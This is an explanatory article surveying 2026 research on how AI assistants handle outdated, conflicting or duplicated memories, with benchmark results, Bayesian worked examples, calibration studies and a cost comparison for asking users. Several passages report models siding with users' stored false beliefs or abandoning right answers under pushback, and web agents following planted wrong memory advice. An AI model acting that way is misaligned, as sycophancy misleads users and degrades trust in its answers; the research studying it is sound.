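Even when the system was right to keep the memory "User is vegetarian," the assistant has to set it aside for Dad's birthday. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Each of its 1,227 test items combines one stored preference and one request with two situations, only one of which calls for using the preference. For example, a user who accepts only single-origin coffee poured by hand asks what to get at a market stall. In one situation her wristband has enough credit for that coffee, and in the other she can afford only coffee from the self-serve urn.

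When the eight models chose from four prepared replies, Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing suitably in both situations for 66.4% of the pairs. When they wrote their own replies, the best result was 18.3%, from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most common mistake was applying the preference in both situations, which every model did in at least 71% of pairs. For example, Claude Opus 5 told the coffee drinker to skip the urn and buy her coffee later at another shop.

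Lu and colleagues scored the written replies strictly. They counted even implicit use of the preference, and they excluded pairs in which a reply covered both possibilities, although such a reply can be good. But even if all the excluded pairs counted as successes, no model would have replied suitably in both situations in more than a third of pairs.

Better retrieval wouldn't solve this problem. In 98.6% of pairs, a filter that checked whether each memory was relevant to the request let the preference through in both situations, since a preference about coffee is relevant to any question about coffee. An instruction that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies raised GPT-6 Astra's score on written replies from 17.9% to 26.8%.

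How developers test models may be part of the cause. *Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026, notes that tests of preference-following always treat following a preference more strongly as better. Tuning a model to do well on such tests does little to teach it when to leave a preference out.

### Changes the user never announces

A user can also make an old memory unusable without mentioning its subject. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who bikes to work every day and says months later that she broke her leg playing basketball. The assistant shouldn't then suggest a bike route for her commute this week.

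Their benchmark contains 400 such cases, which language models generated and human experts reviewed. In half of them, both statements concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. The two statements appear in separate conversations within a history of up to 150,000 tokens. Each case comes with three queries, for a total of 1,200:

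- **Noticing that a belief is outdated.** The query asks directly whether the user still cycles to work.
- **Rejecting a stale premise.** The query asks for a bike maintenance plan on the grounds that the user rides every day.
- **Acting on the new state unprompted.** The query asks for a commuting plan and mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

The table averages the results over both kinds of case. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems, and both used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

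| System | Notices outdated belief | Rejects stale premise | Acts on new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the best of the ordinary models. It usually identified an outdated belief when asked about it directly, but it accepted most outdated premises in queries. Its accuracy on the direct questions was 92% when both statements concerned the same thing and 69% when a change in one part of the user's life affected another.

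Some answers that STALE scores as correct are less certain than its scoring implies. In one case, a user who is used to life in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the model is expected to infer that she no longer lives there, but she could be on holiday. In the case of a cyclist with a broken leg, the memory system should suspend the note about cycling rather than delete it, because the leg will heal. The example of a stale premise refers to "the user" in the third person. If the user herself wrote that she rides every day, her leg might have recovered, and an assistant that mentioned the injury would serve her better than one that rejected her premise.

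LightMem's errors show that a system can retrieve the new evidence and still fail to use it. Chao and colleagues found that the new evidence was among LightMem's top 20 results in 77.5% of cases across the direct questions and the queries with a stale premise. Even in those cases, it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the queries with a stale premise. LightMem could also have resolved the conflict earlier, when it saved the new evidence. Its closest matches at that point included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update.

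CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, makes that decision more carefully when it saves a new fact:

1. A model identifies what the new conversation changes about the user.
2. The system collects old memories on the same subject and on others that the change might affect, so a broken leg leads it to notes about commuting.
3. A model decides whether each of those memories still holds, is stale, has a replacement, or has become uncertain.
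4. When the user makes a request, the system bases its answer only on memories that still hold and blocks premises that rest on the others.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by improving how the model handled direct questions and stale premises. It scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no memory system, on acting unprompted, the test closest to ordinary use. *TRACE* (2026) later ran CUPMem with a Qwen model on 20 cases in which one change affected something else. It scored 81.7% but used around two million tokens.

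### Failing to retrieve and failing to revise

An assistant that suggests a bike route to someone with a broken leg may have missed the conversation about the accident, or it may have drawn no conclusion from it. Li and colleagues designed HorizonBench to separate these two failures. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion comes to prefer direct frameworks after she becomes a chief executive. She mentions the new job but not the new preference.

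The benchmark contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation averaging about 163,000 tokens. For each question, the model chooses from five replies, each suited to a different preference. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference. A model that picks this reply has probably remembered what the user said earlier but failed to update it.

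The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores could fall that low because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

Most of what makes the main test hard also applies to preferences that never changed, so these low scores are weaker evidence of trouble with revision than they seem. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Every model picked the old preference more often than chance would predict, but on average the old preference made up 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with 25% if the errors had been spread evenly.

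A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence of a failure to revise. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations: those expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. Removing the other conversations didn't help. GPT-6 Astra answered 27.0% correctly, compared with 28.5% with the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon answered 58.0% correctly, compared with 63.5%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, though neither came close to a perfect score.

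Such changes are also hard to retrieve. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, worse than the 22.1% for turns picked at random. Someone announcing a promotion has no reason to mention how she likes to discuss philosophy, so her message looks irrelevant to a question about philosophy. Taking notes didn't help either. The same two models wrote notes from the relevant conversations, with instructions to record changed preferences, and then answered from the notes. They scored 21.5% and 42.0%, lower than when they read the conversations themselves.

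People can usually infer the intended change. Given the old preference and the user's messages about the event, at least two of three annotators chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. But someone may still like Socratic discussion after becoming a chief executive, and the survey found that most events leave preferences much as they were. A real assistant could offer the direct framework and keep the discussion open, or ask which she would like, but a multiple-choice test with one right answer doesn't credit either response.

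### A stored note against a calendar entry

A tool result can also contradict a memory. If a stored note lists a meeting in Room A but the calendar lists it in Room B, the assistant should normally go with the calendar, because people record changes there and the assistant has just checked it.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested such conflicts on four Qwen3 models, which have 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). In each of 150 scenarios, the prompt gave the correct value as current information. Without a stored note, all four models chose the right action at least 98% of the time. With a plain outdated note, the smallest model followed it in 19% of cases and the others almost never did. These results may not hold for the much larger models behind the main commercial assistants.

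Hu and Ramachandran then varied four features of the outdated note, testing all 16 combinations. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of cases in which a model followed the note, averaged over the other three features.

| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the heading that labels it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
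| Date it newer than the current information | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Attribute it to an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Put it first instead of last | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

Dating the note later than the current information did the most damage, especially with the two larger models. Nearly the whole effect appeared when the note was just one day newer. A separate check showed that the larger models read the dates correctly, which may be why the later date misled them. A model that can tell which item is newer can apply a newest-wins rule, even where that rule gives the wrong answer. Hu and Ramachandran consider an explanation of this kind plausible but haven't isolated the cause. Restoring the heading that labelled the item as a note removed the effect.

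Following the newer note was somewhat reasonable. The "tool result" in these tests was a dated line of text in the prompt, and the model didn't look anything up. If a calendar entry is from Monday and a note is from Tuesday, the note could report a change that nobody has put in the calendar yet. With a real tool, the assistant also knows when it checked. If it read the calendar a minute ago, an entry created in May is current as of a minute ago. If the memory system gives the model only the May date, the model is more likely to follow a newer note by mistake.

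Labeling each of the conflicting items with its source and date raised the 4B model's accuracy from 37% to 90% and the 8B model's from 41% to 95%. The two smaller models improved to 79% and 72%, but they became reliable only when the outdated note was absent. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made them follow the outdated note more often.

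### What the user believes against verified evidence

A memory can also record a user's belief about the world. If she once said she had learned at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the assistant shouldn't repeat this when she later asks whether it is true. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, call this failure memory-induced sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. Here the user doesn't have to restate her opinion, because the memory system supplies it.

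The tests used Qwen3-8B and the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of factual questions correctly with no memory, and between 56% and 63% with each of seven memory systems. In another task, a memory conflicts with verified evidence, as when the user's favourite laptop has worse specifications than another laptop. Given the full past dialogue, Qwen3-8B followed the memory in 99% of these cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 40%.

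These results depended heavily on the memory system. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the memory in 17% of cases with A-Mem and 98% with Supermemory. Xiang and colleagues traced Qwen3-8B's errors and found that Supermemory mostly failed to retrieve what the model needed. A-Mem always retrieved both the evidence and the conflicting memory, yet Qwen3-8B answered only 26% of questions correctly. Having the evidence in context was usually enough for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the stronger model, but not for Qwen3-8B.

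Verified evidence should win when the question is about what the evidence measures. For example, specifications can settle which laptop is faster. But if the user asks which one she would enjoy using, her liking for a brand is a good reason to recommend it, even if another laptop is faster.

A general warning about memory can also lead an assistant to neglect memories it should use. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate, its accuracy on conflicts with evidence rose by 31.6 points with the full dialogue. But on tasks that called for personal memories, its accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points in each of the four setups they tried.

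### When the assistant is already acting

An assistant working through a many-step task can follow a bad memory at the start and then keep building on the mistake. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) studied this in *The Compliance Trap*, using web agents whose memories are advice on how to do a task, not facts about a user. For example, one correct memory tells the agent to add a product review from the product's own page. The conflicting version tells it to use the account dashboard and warns against using the product page.

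The first experiment used 77 web tasks selected because memory affected the outcome. Five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families received the wrong advice at every step. The agent's first action followed it in 63% to 72% of cases, depending on the model. The agents completed 17% to 31% of the tasks, compared with 23% to 49% without a memory. Qwen3.5-27B, which did best without memory, lost the most, at 25.5 percentage points. The weakest model lost 2.1 points, which could be chance.

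Most agents that went wrong didn't recover. Chen and colleagues counted an agent as recovering if its actions later matched the ones it took without the memory. The two Qwen models recovered in about 13% of cases and two Gemma models in about 32%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Some agents that recovered still failed the task, because an early action can be impossible to undo.

To check that the selection of tasks hadn't produced these results, Chen and colleagues built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 longer tasks in which they knew the right path and the trap in advance. Wrong advice lowered Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 22.5% to about 1%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 32.9% to about 7%. Advice from an unrelated task had almost no effect, so the memory's content caused the damage, not the extra text.

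In one group of these tasks, a memory directly conflicts with the present context. The website shows the agent an explicit correction, but the memory contains an instruction to ignore such corrections. Qwen3.5-27B completed 25% of these tasks without the memory and Gemini 3 Flash completed 23%, but neither model completed any with it.

Helpful memories, however, raised success by 25 to 31 points on MemTrapBench, so switching memory off would lose that benefit. Warning Qwen3.5-27B to verify before acting reduced the damage from wrong advice by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the benefit of good advice by 11 points. The harm also depended on task length, and was close to zero or inconsistent on tasks of about three steps. This suggests that booking one table carries less risk than planning a whole trip.

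Chen and colleagues got better results by having the agent try each task without memory first and retry with a helpful memory only if it failed. On the 77 web tasks, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate to 50.6%, compared with 41.6% when it always had the helpful memory. The method works only if the agent can tell that it has failed and can safely try again. An agent that books the wrong restaurant still gets a normal confirmation, so it may not know to retry.

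## How sure can the assistant be, and does it know?

Evidence can favour one side of a conflict without settling it. Suppose the assistant has two sources on whether a user eats meat. She ticked "vegetarian" on a preferences form, and such forms are right 90% of the time. A program that infers diets from restaurant receipts lists her as a meat eater, and it is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the sources make mistakes independently and that, without them, both answers would be equally likely.

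The sources can disagree in this way in only two situations:

- **She is vegetarian.** Then the form is right and the program is wrong, a combination with a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
- **She eats meat.** Then the form is wrong and the program is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

The chance that she is vegetarian is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The form alone would have given 0.90, and two agreeing sources would have given about 0.95. Whether 0.79 is enough to act on depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

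The result also depends on how common vegetarians are among users. If only one user in ten were vegetarian, the same calculation would give 0.30, and the assistant should lean towards meat. That looks wrong, because people who eat meat rarely tick "vegetarian" by accident. If only 1% of them do, the figure goes back up to 0.81. To weigh a source properly, the assistant needs to know how often the source gives each particular wrong answer, as well as its overall accuracy.

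### One claim, three notes

Now suppose the memory holds the receipt program's claim three times. The program saved it in September, a background process copied it into a summary, and the assistant mentioned it in a reply that the extraction step then saved as a new fact. If the assistant counts these as three independent sources, the two probabilities become 0.9 × 0.3³ = 0.0243 and 0.1 × 0.7³ = 0.0343, and the assistant is now about 59% sure that she eats meat. But the copies added no evidence, so it should still be 79% sure that she is vegetarian.

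Provenance prevents this error because the software can trace all three notes back to one inference and count it once. Comparing the notes' wording is less reliable because a summary usually rephrases what it copies. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that paraphrased documents making one argument can outweigh distinct support for another.

Repetition alone can change which of two conflicting claims a model favours. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. Most models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. Extra training reduced the effect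 of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

Notes can also overlap without being copies. Three receipts from three dinners are separate pieces of evidence, but if the program mistakes every "cauliflower steak" for beef, all three notes may be wrong for the same reason. Together they are stronger evidence than one note but weaker than three independent ones, and how much weaker depends on how correlated their errors are. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether models get this right.

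In each of the 2,976 main test cases, a model saw six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt gave the starting probability, the reports' accuracy and the correlation between errors from the same source, so each case had an exact right answer. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and the weight that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model running without extended reasoning, gave them.

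| Correlation within a source | Exact worth | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku counted three pure copies as almost three separate reports. Starting from 50%, that would turn a correct 65% into about 86%. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, counted the copies as 3.4 and 5.5 reports, respectively. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability whatever the reports said. But at low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one.

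Telling the model to count each source once helped Haiku a great deal when the reports were pure copies, but hurt it when they were independent, because it then ignored good evidence. The same instruction made Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol worse whenever the reports were not pure copies. With independent reports, their typical error rose from nearly zero to about 21 percentage points. A milder instruction, which explained that copies add nothing but separate reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models, but it helped Haiku much less than the strict one. A memory system that knows which notes are copies would do better to merge them before the model sees them.

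The strongest models can therefore do the arithmetic, but a real memory system seldom supplies the numbers. In a follow-up on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact correlation with one of four verbal levels. Opus 5.5 then matched the exact probability in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the exact correlation. The weights can still be close, as when Opus counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 and the correct value was 1.70. So even a rough label such as "from the same receipt program" could help a strong model.

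The memory software should write each note's source label itself. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claimed source changes how much weight models give a statement, even if nothing in the conversation confirms that source. The software shouldn't list the user's doctor as a note's source just because an email claims to be from the doctor.

### Learning how each source goes wrong

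The receipt example assumed that somebody knew how accurate each source was. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) compared software that learns each source's accuracy from data with language models that have to judge the sources for themselves.

They simulated 480 people for 30 days, and repeated the simulation four times with new random numbers. For each person, the software first generated what really happened, such as every meal, workout and night's sleep. It then produced five imperfect records of those events:

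- a long-term profile, which goes out of date
- a planner, which is optimistic
- a daily self-report, which overstates sleep, exercise and home cooking and understates work and socialising
- an objective log of payments and working hours, which is accurate but has gaps
- a device log, which is missing some days altogether

The test had 18 multiple-choice questions about each person, such as how many nights they slept seven hours or more, for a total of 34,560 questions with known answers. In a second version of the test, each method could also abstain.

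The most successful method learned an error table for every source and question. GPT-5.4 first read each record and noted which answer the record supported. For each true answer, the table shows how often the source supported each possible answer. To answer a question about a new person, the software starts with how common each answer is, multiplies by the matching table entry for every source, and chooses the answer with the highest result. This is the receipt example's calculation with more sources and options. The best version also kept separate tables for people with stable habits, people whose habits changed during the month, and people whose behaviour didn't match their self-description. It had to infer which group a new person belonged to, and the grouping added only half a point to its accuracy.

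*Coverage* is the share of questions that a method answers rather than skips. The table gives results for people who were not in the training data. The language models' prompt described each source's usual biases.

| Method | Accuracy if it must answer | Accuracy if it may abstain | Coverage if it may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned error tables | 80.3% | 85.3% | 78.3% |
| Best single source for each question | 77.3% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
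| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 70.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 71.0% | 95.4% |
| Majority vote of the sources | 68.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Most common answer, ignoring all sources | 57.1% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.0% | 48.0% | 98.8% |

Majority vote lost to the best single source by more than eight points because several sources tended to err in the same direction. For example, one simulated person, a 34-year-old vegetarian accountant, ate 52 of 92 meals (57%) at home, so the correct option was "40 to 69%". The planner listed home cooking as a priority every day, which favored "70% or more". The self-report came to 72%. The objective log recorded food deliveries but no groceries or cooking, and it also favored "70% or more". Only the outdated profile supported the right option, and the device log had nothing on diet, so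 the vote was three to one for the wrong answer.

The learned tables gave the right answer in this example. If a planner supports "70% or more" almost regardless of what people eat, its table entries are about the same for every true answer, so they cancel out and the planner has little influence. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky chose the example from cases where the tables were right and at least one leading model was wrong, so it illustrates the method but adds no evidence for it.

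The language models had more trouble weighing the records than reading them. When GPT-5.4 received the same extracted answers as the learned tables, it scored 71.4%, still about nine points lower than the tables. Adding descriptions of the biases raised its score by only 1.1 points, and in the accountant's case changed its right answer to a wrong one. A description that people overstate how much they cook at home doesn't specify by how much, or which of the other sources to rely on instead.

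The comparison favours the learned tables. They and the method that chose the best single source had training data from 216 simulated people whose true behaviour was known, while the language models had none. Giving GPT-5.4 three solved examples per question raised its score from 68.9% to 75.4% in one of the four simulations. Real assistants rarely find out what a user actually ate, though corrections from users could supply some of this information. Real biases are also less regular than simulated ones, and newer models may do better. The result shows how much an assistant could gain from knowing its sources' errors, but doesn't provide an easy way to learn them.

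### Why the models' own abstention barely helped

On 1,000 such questions, the learned tables would make about 197 mistakes if they had to answer everything. If they could abstain, they would answer about 783 and get about 115 wrong. Their answers would be more accurate, but they would have been right on about 135 of the 217 questions they skipped. GPT-5.4 would answer about 954 and get about 277 wrong.

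Every method that abstains needs a way to identify doubtful answers. The learned tables give a probability for each option, so the software abstained when the gap between the two highest probabilities was too small. It set the threshold on a separate group of simulated people, using a score that penalised wrong answers more than skipped ones. In the accountant's case, the gap was 0.30 and the threshold was 0.39, so the version with abstention skipped a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

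The language models only had to add a yes-or-no mark to each answer to show whether they would rather have skipped it. DeepSeek V3.2 never used the mark, Gemini and Qwen used it on less than 2% of questions, and GPT-5.4 used it on roughly 5 to 8%. None gained as much as two points in accuracy. The mark carried some information, since in the run with solved examples GPT-5.4 was right on 46.4% of the questions it would have skipped, compared with 75.4% overall. But it used the mark too rarely to make much difference, and a developer can't adjust a yes-or-no mark to make the model more cautious.

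So part of the problem was that Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky didn't ask the models for a probability, which a developer could have compared with a threshold. Whether that would have worked depends on how well the probability tracks the model's accuracy.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A model has good *calibration* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose an assistant gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, then gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are ten points and zero, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or six points.

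A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If an assistant is right 79% of the time and states 79% confidence for every answer, its error is zero, but nobody can tell from the number which answers to check. *NOVA* (2026), which studies stated confidence in answers drawn from retrieved passages, therefore also uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The assistant that always says 79% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so the penalty for an answer at 90% confidence is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

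Language models' confidence carries information about their accuracy, but it is usually too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but on average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they averaged 58.6%, and most were underconfident on easy science questions. To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. For the one-year range, the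 models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. As the range grew wider, they became underconfident.

Models that reason before answering had an average calibration error of 3.7 points on this test, compared with 15 for the other models, although their guesses were only slightly more accurate. Claude Haiku 3 was the worst calibrated of the group, with a stated confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 53%.

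If the pattern holds for memory, an assistant will be most overconfident about the conflicts that are hardest to settle. A confidence threshold that works on easy questions would then let too many doubtful answers through, so a developer would need to set the threshold using cases that contain real conflicts.

### What pushes confidence up

One cause of inflated confidence is especially relevant to memory. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) argues that when a model knows little about a subject, a claim seems more likely to it merely because the claim appears in the prompt. In their example, a model might give 60% to the claim that someone was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

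In a test on 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B separately rated its confidence in up to ten possible answers to each question. A consistent model's confidence in the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The totals often exceeded that, and on average they were higher for questions the model had answered wrongly.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's remedy is to divide the confidence in one answer by the total for all the possible answers. Suppose an assistant, asked about each claim separately, is 80% sure that a user is vegetarian and 70% sure that she eats meat. Dividing each figure by the 150% total gives 53% and 47%, which is close to even. The full method also considers how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. On two sets of short factual questions, it reduced calibration error by about eight and nine points compared with the best alternative. A similar check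 could be useful for an assistant's memory, since every note there is a claim in the prompt, but they tested the method on general knowledge and biographies, not on memories of a user.

Pressure from the user also distorts confidence. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a model answered trivia and science questions and then received messages trying to persuade it that it was wrong. When confidence was measured by the probability of the model's words, Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error rose by 10 to 20 points on the three sets of questions. Its stated confidence also became less reliable, with the error rising from 22 to 42 points on one set. The model switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. If a user argues with the assistant about her insurance policy and it ends up agreeing with her, its agreement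 is poor evidence that the new answer is right, however confident it sounds.

Some of the inflation may arise when the model puts its confidence into words. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced it to a small set of internal components in two models with 3 billion parameters. Adjusting ten of these components while one of the models stated its confidence cut that model's calibration error from 49 to 11 points on a set of factual questions. Only a developer with access to the model's internals can do this, and larger commercial models may work differently.

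### Confidence when the context disagrees

The studies of trivia and science questions mostly measure what a model knows from training. When an assistant's memories conflict, the doubt comes instead from the text it is given. The closest evidence is from research on retrieved documents. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, a 2022 paper by Hung-Ting Chen, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, found that question-answering models were poorly calibrated when their retrieved passages disagreed. Those models are several generations old.

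More recent work often tests unhelpful passages rather than contradictory ones. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration got worse when none of the retrieved passages helped. With one helpful passage among unhelpful ones, models tended to be underconfident on most types of question. A few irrelevant notes in memory could therefore make an assistant more hesitant than it should be, even if they don't contradict each other.

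Schuster and colleagues gave models two made-up facts that contradicted each other and added "Can't be answered" as a third option. Without any source information, this was the right choice because nothing in the prompt favoured one fact over the other. Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 59%, Llama 3.1 70B gave it 44%, and all three OLMo 2 models gave it 1% or less. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen2.5-32B, gave it only 30%, so size alone didn't make a model more likely to choose it.

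These results fit with the near-perfect answers from Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in the test with six reports. Those models are newer and stronger, but their task was also easier in one respect, because the prompt gave the reliability of each report. Two bare notes about a vegetarian and a steak dinner come with no error rates. Any probability an assistant states about them therefore rests partly on its own guesses about how often people change their diet and how often an extraction step gets a dinner wrong, even though a figure such as 79% can look like a measurement.

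### A useful hedge and a vague one

When the assistant isn't sure, it can tell the user so, but just saying "I'm not sure" rarely helps much. A useful hedge names the alternatives and what would decide between them. For the user whose written insurance policy conflicts with an exception she has heard about, a useful hedge would mention both the policy and the exception, and say what would settle which one applies.

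| Reply | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Requirements can vary, so you may want to check with your insurer." | Very little, since it would fit any question about insurance |
| "You'll probably need a police report." | Prepare a report, without knowing that there may be an exception |
| "Your policy asks for a police report, but in May you told me an agent had waived it. Written confirmation from the insurer would settle which applies." | Ask the insurer for that confirmation |

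The last reply is longer, but it saves the user from having to work out what the problem is. Unlike the vague reply, it is also specific enough to be wrong. If the May conversation was about a different policy, she can point that out. An assistant can add "requirements can vary" to every answer without knowing anything about the case, and a warning on every answer doesn't help her tell which ones are doubtful.

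What to include also depends on who knows the answer. If two notes disagree about the user's diet, she can settle it at once, so the assistant only needs to mention both notes. Telling her that she is 79% likely to be vegetarian would be accurate but wouldn't help her. But she may know no more than the assistant does about the insurance policy, so the reply should tell her where to find out.

Instructions to models often mix the two kinds of hedge. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt for writing balanced reports from several documents. The phrases recommended in the prompt include "it is possible that", which can be vague. The model is also told to attribute information to particular documents and to acknowledge conflicting viewpoints. Both give the reader something to check.

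Another approach tries to make the phrases more exact. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that corrects a model's confidence using questions with known answers, then rewrites the reply with a hedging expression that matches the corrected figure. "Probably" and "almost certainly" would then correspond to different rates of being right. This is better than choosing words by habit, but even a perfectly calibrated "probably" in the table's second reply wouldn't tell the user about the agent.

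An assistant can name the alternatives only if its memory hasn't overwritten them. *Belief Memory* (2026) adds that an agent is unlikely to test an alternative that its memory has dropped. If the memory records only that a software service failed, the agent is less likely to try the service again and may never find out that it now works. The proposed design stores several candidate values for each fact, updates their probabilities as evidence arrives, and shows all of them to the model when it has to act. For the user with the steak dinner, the entry could list "vegetarian" and "eats meat" with a probability for each.

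This design still depends on accurate records of where each observation came from. It combines evidence with a formula called noisy-OR, which in its standard form treats each new observation as an independent reason to believe a claim. Three observations at 70% would raise the probability to 97% (1 − 0.3³). If all three were copies of one receipt, the memory would give the claim a probability of 97% when the evidence supports only 70%.

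## When is it worth asking the user?

An assistant that is 80% sure a user is vegetarian will be wrong about one time in five. A wrong guess wastes a few seconds of her time if she wants a dinner idea, but it could ruin an evening if she wants a non-refundable meal for twelve people. A question could prevent either mistake, but it takes up her time even when the assistant would have guessed right, so it is worth asking only if it saves more trouble than it causes.

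### Comparing the costs

Six quantities are enough for a rough comparison:

- *p*, the probability that the memory the assistant would act on is right
- *L*, the cost to the user if the assistant acts on the wrong one
- *c*, the cost of reading and answering a question
- *d*, the cost of reading a flag
- *q*, the chance that she catches a flagged error in time
- *h*, the cost of a conditional answer, which is longer and leaves the choice to her

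Each response then has an expected loss, its average loss over many similar cases. The table uses the illustrative values *p* = 0.8, *c* = 1.5, *d* = 0.2, *q* = 0.6 and *h* = 1.2. The unit of loss doesn't matter because the choice depends on the ratios between losses.

| Response | Expected cost | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | (1 − *p*)*L* | 0.1 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Flag | *d* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L* | 0.24 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
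| Hedge | *h* | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ask | *c* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When a mistake hardly matters, the assistant should pick. At *L* = 10 it should flag, because the user will catch most errors and a flag takes little time to read. At *L* = 100, she would still miss too many errors for a flag to be enough, and hedging is slightly better than asking. But the assistant can't make a booking conditional on her diet, so it should ask before making one with that much at stake.

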